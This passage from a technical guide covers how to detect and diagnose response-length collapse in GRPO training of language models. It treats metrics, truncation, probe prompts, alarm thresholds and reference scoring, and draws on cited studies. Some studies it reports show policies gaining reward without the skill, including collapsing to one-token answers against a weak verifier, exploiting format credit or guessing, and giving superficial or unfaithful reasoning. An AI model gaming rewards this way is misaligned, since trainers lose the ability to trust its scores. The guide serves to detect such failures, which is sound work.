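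A log should record the lengths of the reasoning, the final answer and any text after it separately, because a change in the final answer's length barely affects the total. The share of responses with empty reasoning should include near-empty reasoning, such as fewer than five tokens before the answer, because a policy may keep a token or two between its reasoning tags.

Mean length also needs to be tracked separately for correct and wrong rollouts. When correct responses are shorter than wrong ones, the overall mean can fall as accuracy rises, even if neither group's mean changes. If the correct responses get shorter, the policy has changed how it answers, and the rising share of correct responses no longer explains the fall. This comparison is best made within each prompt, because a change in which prompts the policy solves can also change the mean length of correct responses.

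For GRPO, von Csefalvay (2026), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, also recommends tracking the correlation between length and reward and the variation in length within each group. Subtracting each prompt's mean length and mean reward before computing the correlation leaves the part that GRPO can act on. Von Csefalvay's sample code warns when the within-group standard deviation of length drops below 10 tokens. A relative threshold would work better, since responses of around 15 tokens will rarely vary by 10 even when nothing is wrong.

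### The probability of ending early

The probability that the policy skips its reasoning can rise well before this shortcut appears in sampled rollouts. For a prompt with a fixed template, one forward pass gives the probability that the response opens with the answer tag instead of reasoning, without generating any text. If the template forces the model to open a reasoning tag, the useful measure is the probability that the model closes that tag immediately.

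If the average probability of a bare answer across prompts rises from 0.1% to 2%, a batch of 1,024 responses will contain about 20 bare answers instead of about one. A plot of mean length would not show this change, but those 20 answers can affect training because GRPO gives a rare correct rollout a large advantage. The forward pass covers only the first token or two, so the log should also include the share of sampled responses that end before an early cutoff, such as token 50.

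### Truncation

A token limit lowers the measured average length when it cuts responses off, because each one is logged at the limit instead of the length it would have reached. The *truncation rate*, the share of responses cut off this way, therefore has to be reported with any plot of length.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose mean response length under GRPO rose from 136 tokens at step 5 to 256, the maximum allowed. On 320 held-out questions, the share of responses that gave an answer in the required format fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and overall accuracy fell from about 50% to 7%. Among the responses that did answer, 65.7% were right, compared with 55.6% before training. The paper acknowledges that it cannot yet tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or ran out of tokens before reaching one. Sampling the trained model again with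 a limit of 1,024 tokens would do much to distinguish these explanations. The spread of lengths also narrowed sharply because most responses stopped at the limit, so a narrowing spread does not prove that the policy has settled on a template.

Averaging only the responses that finished is misleading, because this average can rise even when every response gets shorter. Suppose the limit is 1,000 tokens, five responses finish at 300, and five would have reached 1,200 but stop at the limit. The finished responses average 300 tokens. If training then shortens every response by a quarter, five finish at 225 tokens and five at 900, so the average rises to 562.5. The mean recorded length of all ten responses falls from 650 to 562.5, which understates the true fall from 750. The median is safer, because truncation doesn't affect it as long as fewer than half of the responses reach the limit.

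Truncation also affects what the model learns. A truncated response usually contains no final answer, so it scores 0 and counts as a wrong rollout, which raises the average length of wrong rollouts. Von Csefalvay gives the example of a program that is cut off halfway and fails to compile, although the model was on the right track; training on it teaches the model that shorter responses are safer. Von Csefalvay suggests comparing the rewards of truncated and finished responses. When responses are graded against an answer key, nearly all truncated ones score 0, so it is more useful to measure how many of them turn out right with a higher length limit.

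### Entropy, KL divergence and groups with identical rewards

*Entropy* measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability. Low entropy means that the rollouts for a prompt resemble one another, which leaves GRPO little to compare. But the logged value is usually an average over all tokens, so it also depends on which tokens the response contains. Suppose a response has 200 reasoning tokens with an average entropy of 0.4, and 10 tag and answer tokens with an average of 0.02. The overall average is 0.38. Without the reasoning it is 0.02, even if the policy is no more certain about any given token than before. Falling entropy can therefore result from lost reasoning rather than give separate warning of it. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that many tokens in long responses are formatting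 or connecting words with little influence on the solution.

The per-token average of KL divergence can jump when responses get shorter, and it can stay tiny even when the policy changes drastically at a single token. A policy that skips its reasoning may differ from the starting model mainly at the first token. If the probability of opening with the answer has gone from 0.01 to 0.99, the GRPO estimate of KL at that token is 3.6. Averaged over a 10-token response, this gives 0.36, but an equally large change at one token of a 200-token response would give only 0.018. Summing KL over each response avoids both effects.

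The share of groups with identical rewards measures how much of the batch provides no signal about correctness. As it grows, the rest of the objective has more influence over length. A length penalty makes this measure useless if it is calculated from the total reward, because correct answers of different lengths then receive different rewards. The log counts an all-correct group as informative even though it provides a signal only about length. The trainer should calculate the share from the correctness part of the reward alone.

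### What TRL and verl log

The metric names below come from two mid-2026 guides. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents the TRL library, and verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明* lists settings and metrics in Chinese. A dash means the guide lists no such metric.

| Quantity | TRL | verl |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | `completions/mean_length` | `response_length/mean` |
| Shortest and longest | `completions/min_length`, `completions/max_length` | `response_length/min`, `response_length/max` |
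| Mean length of finished responses | `completions/mean_terminated_length` | – |
| Truncation rate | `completions/clipped_ratio` | `response_length/clip_ratio` |
| Median and percentiles | – | – |
| Reasoning and final answer separately | – | – |
| Correct and wrong rollouts separately | – | – |
| Share with empty reasoning | – | – |
| Probability of ending early | – | – |
| Entropy | `entropy` | `actor/entropy` |
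| KL from the starting model | `kl` | `actor/kl_loss` |
| Share with identical rewards in the group | `frac_reward_zero_std` | – |

TRL logs `kl` only if the coefficient `beta` is above zero, and `beta` defaults to zero. In verl, `actor/kl_loss` and `actor/entropy` depend on settings that are off by default. verl logs `actor/ppo_kl` without those settings, but this metric compares the policy with its own previous version, so it can stay small at every step while the policy moves a long way from where it started.

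Some other metric names are also misleading. TRL's `reward_std` measures spread across the full batch. If the policy always solves half of the prompts and never solves the rest, `reward_std` is about 0.5 even though the rewards within each group are identical. Von Csefalvay treats this metric as the spread within groups and calls it the most important one for GRPO, but `frac_reward_zero_std` would reveal the problem. Von Csefalvay's code for warning about variation in length uses a metric called `completions/length_std`, which Hugging Face does not list. The code skips the check if the metric is missing, so someone who copied it might never get the warning.

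In verl, `response_length/mean` counts aborted samples as having zero length, while the score averages leave them out. If 5% of generations fail, the mean length drops by 5%, but the average score doesn't reflect the failures. `response_length_non_aborted/mean` excludes aborted samples. verl's default limit is only 512 response tokens, which would cut off a good deal of mathematical reasoning. verl-omni, a related library for training diffusion models, logs the share of groups with identical rewards as `zero_std_ratio`. Its *Training Metrics* notes that the average spread of rewards within groups usually starts to decline before that share jumps. The same two lines of code would compute both metrics for text.

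A trainer can add most of the missing metrics without changing either library. TRL logs the mean of each reward function under its name, so a zero-weight function that returns the number of reasoning tokens will track their mean without affecting training. In verl, setting `trainer.rollout_data_dir` saves each step's rollouts, and a short script can then compute medians, percentiles and any other metric in the table that depends only on the text and its score. TRL went from version 1.6.0 to at least 1.10.0 later in the year, so the names need checking against the installed version.

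### Probe prompts

A change in the mix of prompts can produce a trend in mean response length without any change in the policy. Suppose easy prompts get responses of 150 tokens and hard ones 450. With equal numbers of each, the mean is 300. If 70% of the prompts later in the run are easy, the mean is 240, a fall of 20%. Sorting the dataset by difficulty or using a curriculum also changes the mix during a run. Filters that drop prompts the policy always solves raise the mean, because the remaining prompts are harder and get longer responses, and this can hide a real decline.

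The remedy is a fixed set of *probe prompts*, which the trainer keeps out of training and samples at regular intervals. Sampling four responses to each of 64 prompts every ten steps would add about 2.5% to the number of responses generated in a run with 1,024 rollouts per step. The set should have the same mix of difficulty as the training data. The template, temperature and other sampling settings have to stay the same throughout, and the first measurement should come before the first update. A token limit well above the one used in training shows how long responses would be without truncation.

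The validation defaults in verl can hide a gradual collapse in length. They take one response per prompt at temperature 0, which means always choosing the most likely token. A policy that skips its reasoning 40% of the time during training may never skip it at temperature 0. Once skipping the reasoning becomes the most likely opening, the validation responses all change at once, so a gradual shift looks sudden. Validation should instead use the training temperature and sample several responses per prompt. The listed validation metrics cover scores and the number of conversation turns but not response length, so length has to be measured from the generated text.

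### How much noise to expect

Some of the movement from step to step is chance. With $M$ prompts, $m$ rollouts for each, and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across all rollouts, the standard error of the mean length is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{Mm}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the lengths of two rollouts for the same prompt. Hard prompts tend to get eight long responses and easy ones eight short responses, so $\rho$ is well above zero.

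A batch might have 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each, a standard deviation in length of 200 tokens, and a correlation of 0.5 between the lengths of rollouts from the same prompt. Treating the 1,024 rollouts as independent gives a standard error for the mean length of 200/32, or about 6 tokens. The correlation multiplies the variance of the mean by 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, so the true standard error is about 13 tokens, the same as for about 228 independent rollouts. Doubling the rollouts per prompt to 16 would reduce the error only to 12.9 tokens, whereas doubling the number of prompts would reduce it to 9.4.

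Dividing the standard deviation of the 128 prompt averages by $\sqrt{128}$ gives the same standard error without an estimate of $\rho$. Here that is 150/11.3, again about 13.

Probe prompts measure changes in length more precisely than ordinary training batches because comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts removes the variance between prompts, which is half of the total in this example. The noise in the difference between two probe measurements, with 256 responses each, is 12.5 tokens, compared with about 19 between two training batches with four times as many responses.

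### An alarm rule

These numbers can be turned into a rule. The following one is an illustration, and a real run would need its own figures.

Suppose the trainer sampled 16 rollouts for each of 400 prompts before the run, and the starting model averaged 300 tokens. With the same standard deviation and correlation, this baseline has a standard error of about 7 tokens. The difference between it and the mean length in one training step has a standard error of about 15. The alarm goes off when the mean length is more than three standard errors, or 45 tokens, below the baseline for two steps in a row. A single step would fall that low by chance about once in 740 steps, but two in a row almost never would.

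This rule would miss a shortcut in its early stages. If 10% of the responses went from 300 tokens to 10, the mean would fall by only 29 tokens. A second alarm should track the share of responses with empty reasoning. If that share was 1% in the baseline, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 3.3%, though the normal approximation is rough for such small shares.

The baseline must be fixed, because a rolling average would follow a slow decline downwards and never trigger the alarm. Yang and colleagues take a fixed reference for entropy from the average over the first steps of training, and penalise the policy when entropy falls below a set fraction of it. For length, a baseline taken from the first steps may come too late. In the run on a single geometry problem, answers lost most of their length within 20 steps, before accuracy fell, so the baseline should come from the model before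 training.

Both alarms detect a change but don't show whether it is harmful. When one goes off, the person running the training should save a checkpoint and read a few dozen of the shortest responses. Periodic saving is off by default in verl, so there may be no earlier checkpoint for comparison unless it was turned on.

### How much warning the signals give

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) sets thresholds for training measures before each run and acts when a measure crosses one. Verma reports that failing runs usually show signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward drops. The recommended starting thresholds are entropy below 0.10 for about ten steps and KL divergence above about 0.5. In the typical entropy collapse, which Verma saw with Qwen3-14B, entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, and the rollouts within a group become identical.

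These thresholds come from one person's runs on a few GPUs, and some of those runs are evidence against relying on entropy alone. In a search agent built on a 4B model, entropy fell slowly from about 0.73 towards 0.64, and accuracy on two sets of simple questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points between steps 500 and 750. Another run used Clip-Cov, a change to the loss meant to prevent entropy collapse. Its test results improved early on, but its response length later collapsed.

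For an agent that searches over several turns, the number of turns can be a better signal than the number of tokens. In four of Verma's failed experiments with an alternative reward scheme, the number of turns became erratic about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests a warning when the number of turns reaches 1.5 times the baseline. A collapse towards short answers would mean fewer turns, so detecting it would also require a warning when the number falls well below the baseline.

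Verma also tracks median length and tokens per correct answer, both as signs of length inflation. Tokens per correct answer is a poor guide to collapse because it improves when responses shrink faster than accuracy falls. In the length-penalty experiment by Dai and colleagues, the Qwen3-8B model that lost 42 points on AIME 2024 went from about 20,700 tokens per correct answer to about 6,300, which would look like a threefold gain in efficiency.

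Length can also change only after accuracy has fallen. Verma trained one search agent with a reward that combined points for a correct answer with points for well-grounded, well-formatted searching. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while average exact match on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Length and truncation went out of control only at step 1,302. Verma first thought the token limit was the cause and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

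## Telling collapse from useful shortening

A falling length curve looks much the same whether the policy has stopped padding its responses or stopped solving the problems. A trainer can find out whether performance has dropped by scoring the policy on held-out, harder and unfamiliar problems. Making the policy reason again and comparing it with a model trained to answer directly help to explain a drop. Reading its responses can also reveal losses that no score measures.

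### Scoring a reference measure

The trainer should give the same held-out questions to checkpoints from before and after the fall in length, using the same prompt, token limit and sampling temperature. If training used exact match, the trainer should score these answers another way, such as with a judge that accepts correct answers in any form. Comparing the scores with the training reward gives four cases.

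| Length has fallen, and... | Reference measure holds or rises | Reference measure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward holds or rises | Useful shortening, unless the trainer also wanted the reasoning | Collapse: the policy gets the reward without the skill |
| Training reward falls | Probably a change in the form of answers, or harder prompts; check the program that extracts the answer | General breakdown; go back to a saved checkpoint |

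The top-right cell is over-optimization. The reward curve cannot reveal it, as some of the single-problem runs described earlier showed.

Before using the table, the trainer should split the reward into its parts. In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer medical questions by searching the web. One version of their reward gave points for the required format whether or not the answer was correct. The format score rose steadily, while the correctness score fluctuated without a clear trend. Anyone watching only the total reward could have mistaken better formatting for progress.

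Small differences also need care. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, the later checkpoint misses 40 that the earlier one got right and solves 25 that the earlier one missed. Accuracy has fallen by 3 points. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains among $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which is 1.6 points here. If nothing had really changed, chance would still produce a difference this large about 6% of the time. More questions would help, and so would several responses to each.

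### A model that ended at one token

In some runs the reference measure clearly shows whether shortening is collapse or useful. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models by GRPO on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks. Each task has a rubric, a list of criteria with positive or negative weights. A language model, called the verifier, decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the sum of the weights of those criteria divided by the total positive weight. The diagnosis works the same way here as it does with an exact-match reward.

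With LFM2 24B as the verifier, the mean response length of Qwen3 1.7B fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. Three stronger models not used in training graded the policies at step 99. The table gives their average scores for the three model sizes trained against this verifier.

| Policy | Hard tasks, before | Hard tasks, after | All tasks, before | All tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
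| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The 1.7B model lost nearly all of its ability. The verifier seems a likely cause. On a sample of criteria from hard tasks, its verdicts matched those of the three graders only 52% of the time, and the correlation was close to zero. A reward based on such verdicts would hardly distinguish a full answer from a single token. But the 8B model improved slightly under the same verifier, and Plesner and colleagues do not establish why the smallest model failed. These are single runs, so chance may also have contributed.

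Another run by Plesner and colleagues shows why response length can't replace the reference measure. When Qwen3 8B trained against a copy of itself as the verifier, its score on all tasks fell from 0.33 to 0.11. They report poor or collapsed training for runs with this verifier, with little or slow growth in response length. An alarm triggered only by short responses might never have gone off.

A strong grader is affordable as a reference measure because it grades few responses. At the study's prices, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $133.20 per 1,000 HealthBench tasks, so grading one response to each of the 140 evaluation tasks would cost about $19 per checkpoint.

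### Harder and unfamiliar problems

An easy test set can hide a collapse. Dai and colleagues trained a model too long with a length penalty, and school-level word problems did not reveal its collapse.

A test set can also be too hard to reveal collapse. On the hard HealthBench tasks, the one-token model's score fell by only 0.05, because the starting model had scored 0.08. Its score on the other tasks, inferred from the formula that combines them with the hard ones, fell from about 0.42 to 0.03. The most informative problems are those the starting model solves some of the time, and more often when it reasons than when it answers immediately. Anyone who tested the model with forced immediate answers before training may already have a list of these problems.

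Testing the policy on unfamiliar kinds of problems can show whether it has learned a shortcut that works only on the kind it was trained on. After training on algebra with integer answers, for example, the trainer could test it on geometry, code and questions whose answers are phrases. If accuracy holds on new algebra problems but drops on the others, the short responses depend on something particular to the training data.

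### Making the trained model reason

If accuracy has dropped, the policy may have lost the ability to reason or may only have stopped using it. The mildest test is to ask for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt. If the policy still answers without reasoning, the trainer can supply the opening of the response, such as the first 30 tokens of the starting model's reasoning, and let the policy continue.

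The result means little without the starting model's accuracy both when it reasons and when it has to answer at once. Here are three invented cases, with accuracy in percent.

| Starting model, answering at once | Starting model, reasoning | Trained model, as it now answers | Trained model, made to reason | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 45 | 68 | It can still reason but has stopped doing so |
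| 30 | 70 | 45 | 46 | Training has damaged its reasoning |
| 68 | 70 | 75 | 74 | Reasoning hardly helps on these questions |

A low score after forcing is weaker evidence than a high one, because the supplied opening may confuse the model. Running the same procedure on the starting model checks for this. If forcing lowers the starting model's accuracy too, the low score comes from the procedure.

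An informal experiment with Qwen3-4B illustrates a change in habit. The researchers trained the model on mathematics using GRPO with a length penalty on correct answers. Before and after training, they asked it to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained one. Before training, the model checked every word and gave the right count in 94% of attempts. After training, it was right in 84%, and in half of the failures it had gone through the text paragraph by paragraph and found no mistakes. When prompted to think step by step, the trained model went back to checking word by word. With about 100 attempts per model, the drop in accuracy is suggestive but not certain.

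### Comparing with a model trained to answer directly

A direct-answer model provides a baseline for accuracy without written reasoning. To build it, the trainer takes the starting checkpoint and questions used for reinforcement learning and fine-tunes on the reference answers alone. If the collapsed policy does no better than this baseline, reinforcement learning has used far more compute than supervised training for no gain in accuracy. If a policy that reasons does clearly better than both, the collapse has reduced accuracy.

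Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, made this comparison on four datasets. Their main reward was the log-probability of the reference answer after the model's own reasoning:

$$R = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid p, z)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $z$ the reasoning and $a^*$ the reference answer. Unlike exact match, this reward gives a useful signal even when the reference is a whole proof, which no sampled answer would reproduce word for word. MATH and DeepScaleR contain mathematics problems with short answers, NuminaProof contains proofs, and Alpaca contains general instructions with mostly long answers.

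The table reports *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token of the reference answer. Lower is better, and 1 would mean perfect prediction. The lengths include both the reasoning and its formatting tokens, so an output with no reasoning has a length of 5.

| Model and data | Reasoning length, before and after | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, log-probability reward | Perplexity, direct-answer model |
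|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH | 327 to 299 | 67.29 | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 222 to 381 | 8.92 | 1.55 | 1.99 |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 355 to 437 | 137.25 | 2.30 | 2.74 |
| Qwen 3B, DeepScaleR | 218 to 533 | 13.12 | 1.80 | 2.14 |
| Llama 3B, NuminaProof | 474 to 9 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen 3B, NuminaProof | 226 to 5 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Llama 3B, Alpaca | 134 to 14 | 3.85 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
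| Qwen 3B, Alpaca | 84 to 17 | 4.04 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

On the two mathematics sets, the policies kept their reasoning and beat the direct-answer models, by a much larger margin in accuracy than in perplexity. Llama solved 43.3% of MATH problems after reinforcement learning and 14.4% after direct-answer training. On NuminaProof and Alpaca, the reasoning almost disappeared and the policies matched the direct-answer models almost exactly.

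Perplexity is the training reward in another form, measured on new examples, so it is not an independent measure of whether anything of value was lost on the proofs. A model can predict a given proof equally well with and without reasoning and still write worse proofs of its own without it. Someone would have to grade the model's own proofs to find out whether they got worse.

The mathematics results also depend on how the model picks its tokens. The 43.3% comes from always taking the most likely token, and a model trained with an exact-match reward scored about the same that way, at 42.7%. When sampling at temperature 1, the first model scored 34.7% and the exact-match model scored 41.4%. A trainer should therefore score checkpoints with the decoding settings that users will have.

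### Nine tokens and a healthy reward

The research-forecasting run in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* is harder to judge than the one-token model. Its reward gave +3 for choosing the better of two ideas and −3 for choosing the worse one, plus up to one point for two format markers. If a policy always follows the format and chooses correctly with probability $p$, its average reward is

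$$3p - 3(1-p) + 1 = 6p - 2$$

This formula doesn't include the reasoning. Once the model reliably follows the format, the reward curve is the accuracy curve on a different scale, so reward could return to its old level even after responses had shrunk to 9 tokens.

The paper also reports training a direct-answer model and two policies that first learned from a small set of written reasons. The table gives accuracy in percent. Each test shows the model a pair of ideas in both orders and counts as correct only if the model chooses the better idea both times, so guessing scores about 25%.

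| Qwen3-8B | Held-out pairs | Pairs from other fields | Independent test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with reasoning | 25.3 | 12.6 | 20.1 |
| Direct-answer model | 77.1 | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| DAPO alone (lost its reasoning) | 72.7 | 46.0 | 65.9 |
| Written reasons, then DAPO | 71.4 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| Written reasons, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4 | 49.1 | 67.5 |

If the DAPO scores come from a checkpoint after the collapse, the policy stopped explaining its answers but lost very little accuracy. It did about as well as the two policies trained on written reasons, and the direct-answer model beat all three on the held-out pairs. The policies trained on written reasons led by two to three points on pairs from other fields. With 705 such pairs, each score has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the lead is weak evidence that reasoning helps on unfamiliar material. The independent test set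 doesn't strengthen that evidence, because those two policies came first and last among the four trained models.

Splitting the test pairs by description length, a suspected cue, shows a weakness that the averages hide. The DAPO policy that lost its reasoning was right on 78.7% of pairs when the better idea had the longer description, but on only 66.3% when it had the shorter one. The DAPO policy that kept its reasoning had almost the same gap, 77.4% against 64.7%, so the loss of reasoning doesn't seem to explain it. The direct-answer model had a smaller gap, 78.5% against 75.8%. Description length seems to have influenced both DAPO policies.

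The run's place in the table of rewards and reference measures therefore depends on whether the trainer wanted only labels or also wanted reasons.

### Reading samples

A count of reasoning tokens can't show whether the reasoning is good. The trainer should read a few dozen random responses, along with responses to questions on which the earlier and later checkpoints disagree. The trainer can cover the final answer and check whether the reasoning leads to it.

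In the forecasting study, the Dr. GRPO policy had the best accuracy of the trained models on both unfamiliar test sets. But its reasoning shrank during training, and it often justified its choices superficially, for instance by calling one idea more recent when neither description contained a date. Recency may still have been a useful cue. In the training pairs, the newer idea won 57% of the time and the older one 18% (in the rest, both ideas came from the same year), so a policy that could infer an idea's age from its methods would often be right, even if its stated reason was useless to a researcher.

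The grader's verdicts also need to be read. In the verifier study, two human experts checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no errors, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. In a separate sample, the three graders all agreed on 81.5% of criteria. The criteria they disagreed on are the natural place to start reading.

### When shorter responses are also better

The final version of the *QuarkMedSearch* agent passed the main tests while its responses got shorter. Lin and colleagues started from Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search model with 30 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on the shortest correct search for each question, then trained it with GRPO. During GRPO, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, or 0.8 if the format was wrong, and an incorrect answer earned 0. Response length fell steadily as the reward rose.

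The table gives results on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long searches, in its Chinese and English versions.

| Measure | Chinese, before GRPO | Chinese, after | English, before GRPO | English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 55.4 | 57.6 | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| Searches finished within the limits (%) | 67.6 | 72.5 | 58.0 | 63.5 |
| Tool calls per correct answer | 28.1 | 24.0 | 40.0 | 37.1 |

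The share of finished searches rose by about 5 points, which is more than accuracy did. A good part of the improvement may therefore have come from searches that no longer ran out of room, much as the *CodeReasoner* model improved when it stopped producing endless reasoning. On a medical benchmark of 140 questions, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 55.7%, a difference of about five questions. None of these gains is large. But the reference measures moved in the same direction as the reward on medical and general questions alike, which is the pattern to expect from useful shortening. (The length here covers a whole search over many turns, so it says little about how short a single chain of reasoning can safely become.)

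An explicit length reward can also shorten responses without lowering accuracy. *SmartThinker* (2026) uses a reward that steers responses towards an estimated optimal length, which it updates as the policy changes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, average length over four benchmarks fell from 5,575 to 3,583 tokens, while average accuracy rose from 55.8% to 56.5%, with a slight gain on each benchmark. Length fell least, by 28%, on the LiveCode programming problems, which were hardest for the model. During training, the estimated optimum generally stayed below the actual length, which *SmartThinker* interprets as a sign that overlong reasoning is widespread.

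Some large drops in response length barely affect scores on the benchmarks used. The vision-language model whose responses collapsed in length under GSPO still scored almost as well as the one trained with GRPO. Short responses seem to have been nearly enough for those visual benchmarks.

The margin between harmless and harmful shortening can be narrow. Dai and colleagues shortened responses considerably without harm in some runs, but accuracy collapsed in the run that shortened them most. A trainer with saved checkpoints can find where shortening starts to reduce accuracy by plotting reference accuracy against mean length. The checkpoint to keep is the one with the shortest responses whose accuracy is still within the noise of the best, provided this holds on hard problems as well as easy ones.

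### A passing dip

Length sometimes falls early in a run and then recovers. In experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the log-probability reward initially shortened the reasoning on all four datasets. The length recovered on MATH and DeepScaleR, but on NuminaProof and Alpaca it fell to around 10 tokens and stayed there. Exact-match training on the mathematics sets showed no such dip, so these recoveries are not a reason to assume that a dip under exact-match training will pass.

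The length gap explains how the dip began. For 100 problems from each dataset, the researchers had the starting model write 1,000 chains of reasoning per problem and correlated each chain's length with its reward, the log-probability of the correct answer. Within a problem, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower reward in both MATH and NuminaProof. Pooling all the NuminaProof samples gave a slightly positive correlation, which would have wrongly predicted that length would grow. The within-problem correlation therefore gave the same forecast for both datasets, although length recovered on only one of them.

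The two differed in how much reasoning could eventually add. On MATH, a policy that learned to reason well could far outperform one that answered directly. On NuminaProof, reasoning didn't help the model predict the reference proof, even after the researchers had first got it used to answering after reasoning. That preparation kept the reasoning at roughly 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity stayed close to the direct-answer model's. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have no complete explanation, but they offer two possible ones. Long reasoning may take longer to learn, or a long answer may give the model enough room to work things out internally as it writes.

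The mathematics runs also had a small KL penalty, which the main runs on long answers lacked. Training time may matter too. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point to earlier work by Tang and others, in which a related reward beat direct-answer training on long answers after about ten times as much training. So "never recovered" means only that length did not recover within the training budget.

Answer length can also fall and then level off without rising again. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that when a mathematics model was rewarded only for correct answers, its output length fell rapidly at first and then stayed steady. Wu's runs suggest one harmless reason, which is that the model stops adding text after its final answer.

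During a dip in length, the trainer can judge whether recovery is still possible by checking how many responses contain reasoning, because on-policy training can reinforce reasoning only if the policy still produces it. If 10% of responses contain reasoning, about 57% of groups of eight include at least one such response. At 1% the figure is 8%, and at 0.1% it is below 1%, or about one group per step in a batch of 128 prompts. A trainer might therefore let a run continue while the reference measure holds and responses with reasoning remain common, and stop it when either condition fails. Waiting is much safer with a saved checkpoint from before the dip.

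### The loss of readable reasoning

Readable reasoning can matter even when no accuracy score drops. Developers may need it, for example, to find out why a model failed. The trainer has to decide before the run whether readable reasoning is part of the goal. If it is, the reference measures should include the share of responses with usable reasoning, along with accuracy.

Shorter reasoning is not necessarily less honest, however. In the informal Qwen3-4B experiment, the researchers also measured *faithfulness*, which is how well the written reasoning reflects what led to the answer. They gave the model multiple-choice questions, then gave them again with a hint that pointed to one option, such as a professor's opinion. Among cases where the model switched to the hinted option, they counted a response as faithful if its reasoning used the hint as grounds for the choice. As the length penalty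 shortened responses, the share of faithful responses rose, both in this model and in two others.

Faithfulness may have increased only because short responses were already more faithful and the penalty produced more of them. The researchers tested this by combining the trained model's distribution of lengths with the starting model's faithfulness at each length. In the run with the strongest penalty, the change in lengths left about 59% of the increase in faithfulness unexplained.

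Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite effect, but they measured faithfulness differently, by searching the reasoning for words that referred to the hint. A response that mentions the professor, claims to reason independently and then gives the professor's answer would count as faithful by their method but unfaithful by the newer one. When the later researchers applied both definitions to Arora and Zanette's models, they got very different figures, and under the newer definition faithfulness again increased with the penalty. The position of the hint in the prompt also changed the results considerably.

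This evidence covers moderate shortening, where the models kept writing reasoning and accuracy on competition mathematics held up in a rough check with one attempt per problem. The evidence doesn't extend to a policy that answers in nine tokens or one, because such a response contains no reasoning to judge as faithful or unfaithful. A faithfulness score that leaves out empty responses could improve while reasoning disappears from most of the output, so the trainer should report the share of empty responses alongside the score.

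## Preventing and reversing a collapse

A remedy for shrinking responses has to address the cause. Loosening the matching rule won't help if the policy skips its reasoning because the questions are easy to guess, and harder questions won't correct a loss function that gives short responses extra weight. Most remedies can make responses too long if applied too strongly. The published tests mostly start from a model that hasn't collapsed, so they are better evidence about preventing a collapse than about reversing one.

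### Changing the matching rule, the questions or the loss

If final answers are losing words that the trainer wants, the likely cause is the matching rule, and the remedy is to give partial credit or use a judge. This is supported more by the arithmetic of the rewards than by experiments. Changing the rule cannot bring back lost reasoning, because these rules score only the final answer. A rule as loose as containment, which accepts any answer that includes the reference answer, also rewards lists of guesses.

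Guessable questions need a different remedy. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so a group of eight blind guesses has a 90% chance of containing at least one correct answer. GRPO reinforces that answer whenever another guess in the group is wrong. Removing the options and asking for the answer in words makes lucky guesses much rarer. Where that is impossible, the trainer can drop questions that the starting model answers about as well without reasoning as with it. This filtering leaves a harder set of questions, so more groups contain no correct rollout and provide no signal. In the research-forecasting and audio runs described below, the models lost their reasoning on multiple-choice questions, but neither study tried open questions for comparison.

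The trainer can also add problems that need reasoning. In the ViRL39K experiment, adding mathematics problems prevented the collapse under GSPO but did not improve scores on the visual benchmarks. With such a mixture, a policy may reason at length about mathematics and still answer visual questions in a few words, so the trainer needs to track length separately for each type of question.

Changing the loss makes sense when the forecast based on $1/L$ predicts shortening and the forecast with equal token weights does not. The trainer can then average the loss over tokens or divide it by a constant. For GSPO, the equivalent change is LUSPO. All three changes give long responses more influence, so they can produce rambling if correct responses tend to be long.

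### Rewarding the reasoning

The best evidence for scoring the reasoning itself comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts sound as input, by GRPO for 400 steps on questions about audio clips. The outcome reward gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the required format. The full reward was

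$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.15\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{256}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens.

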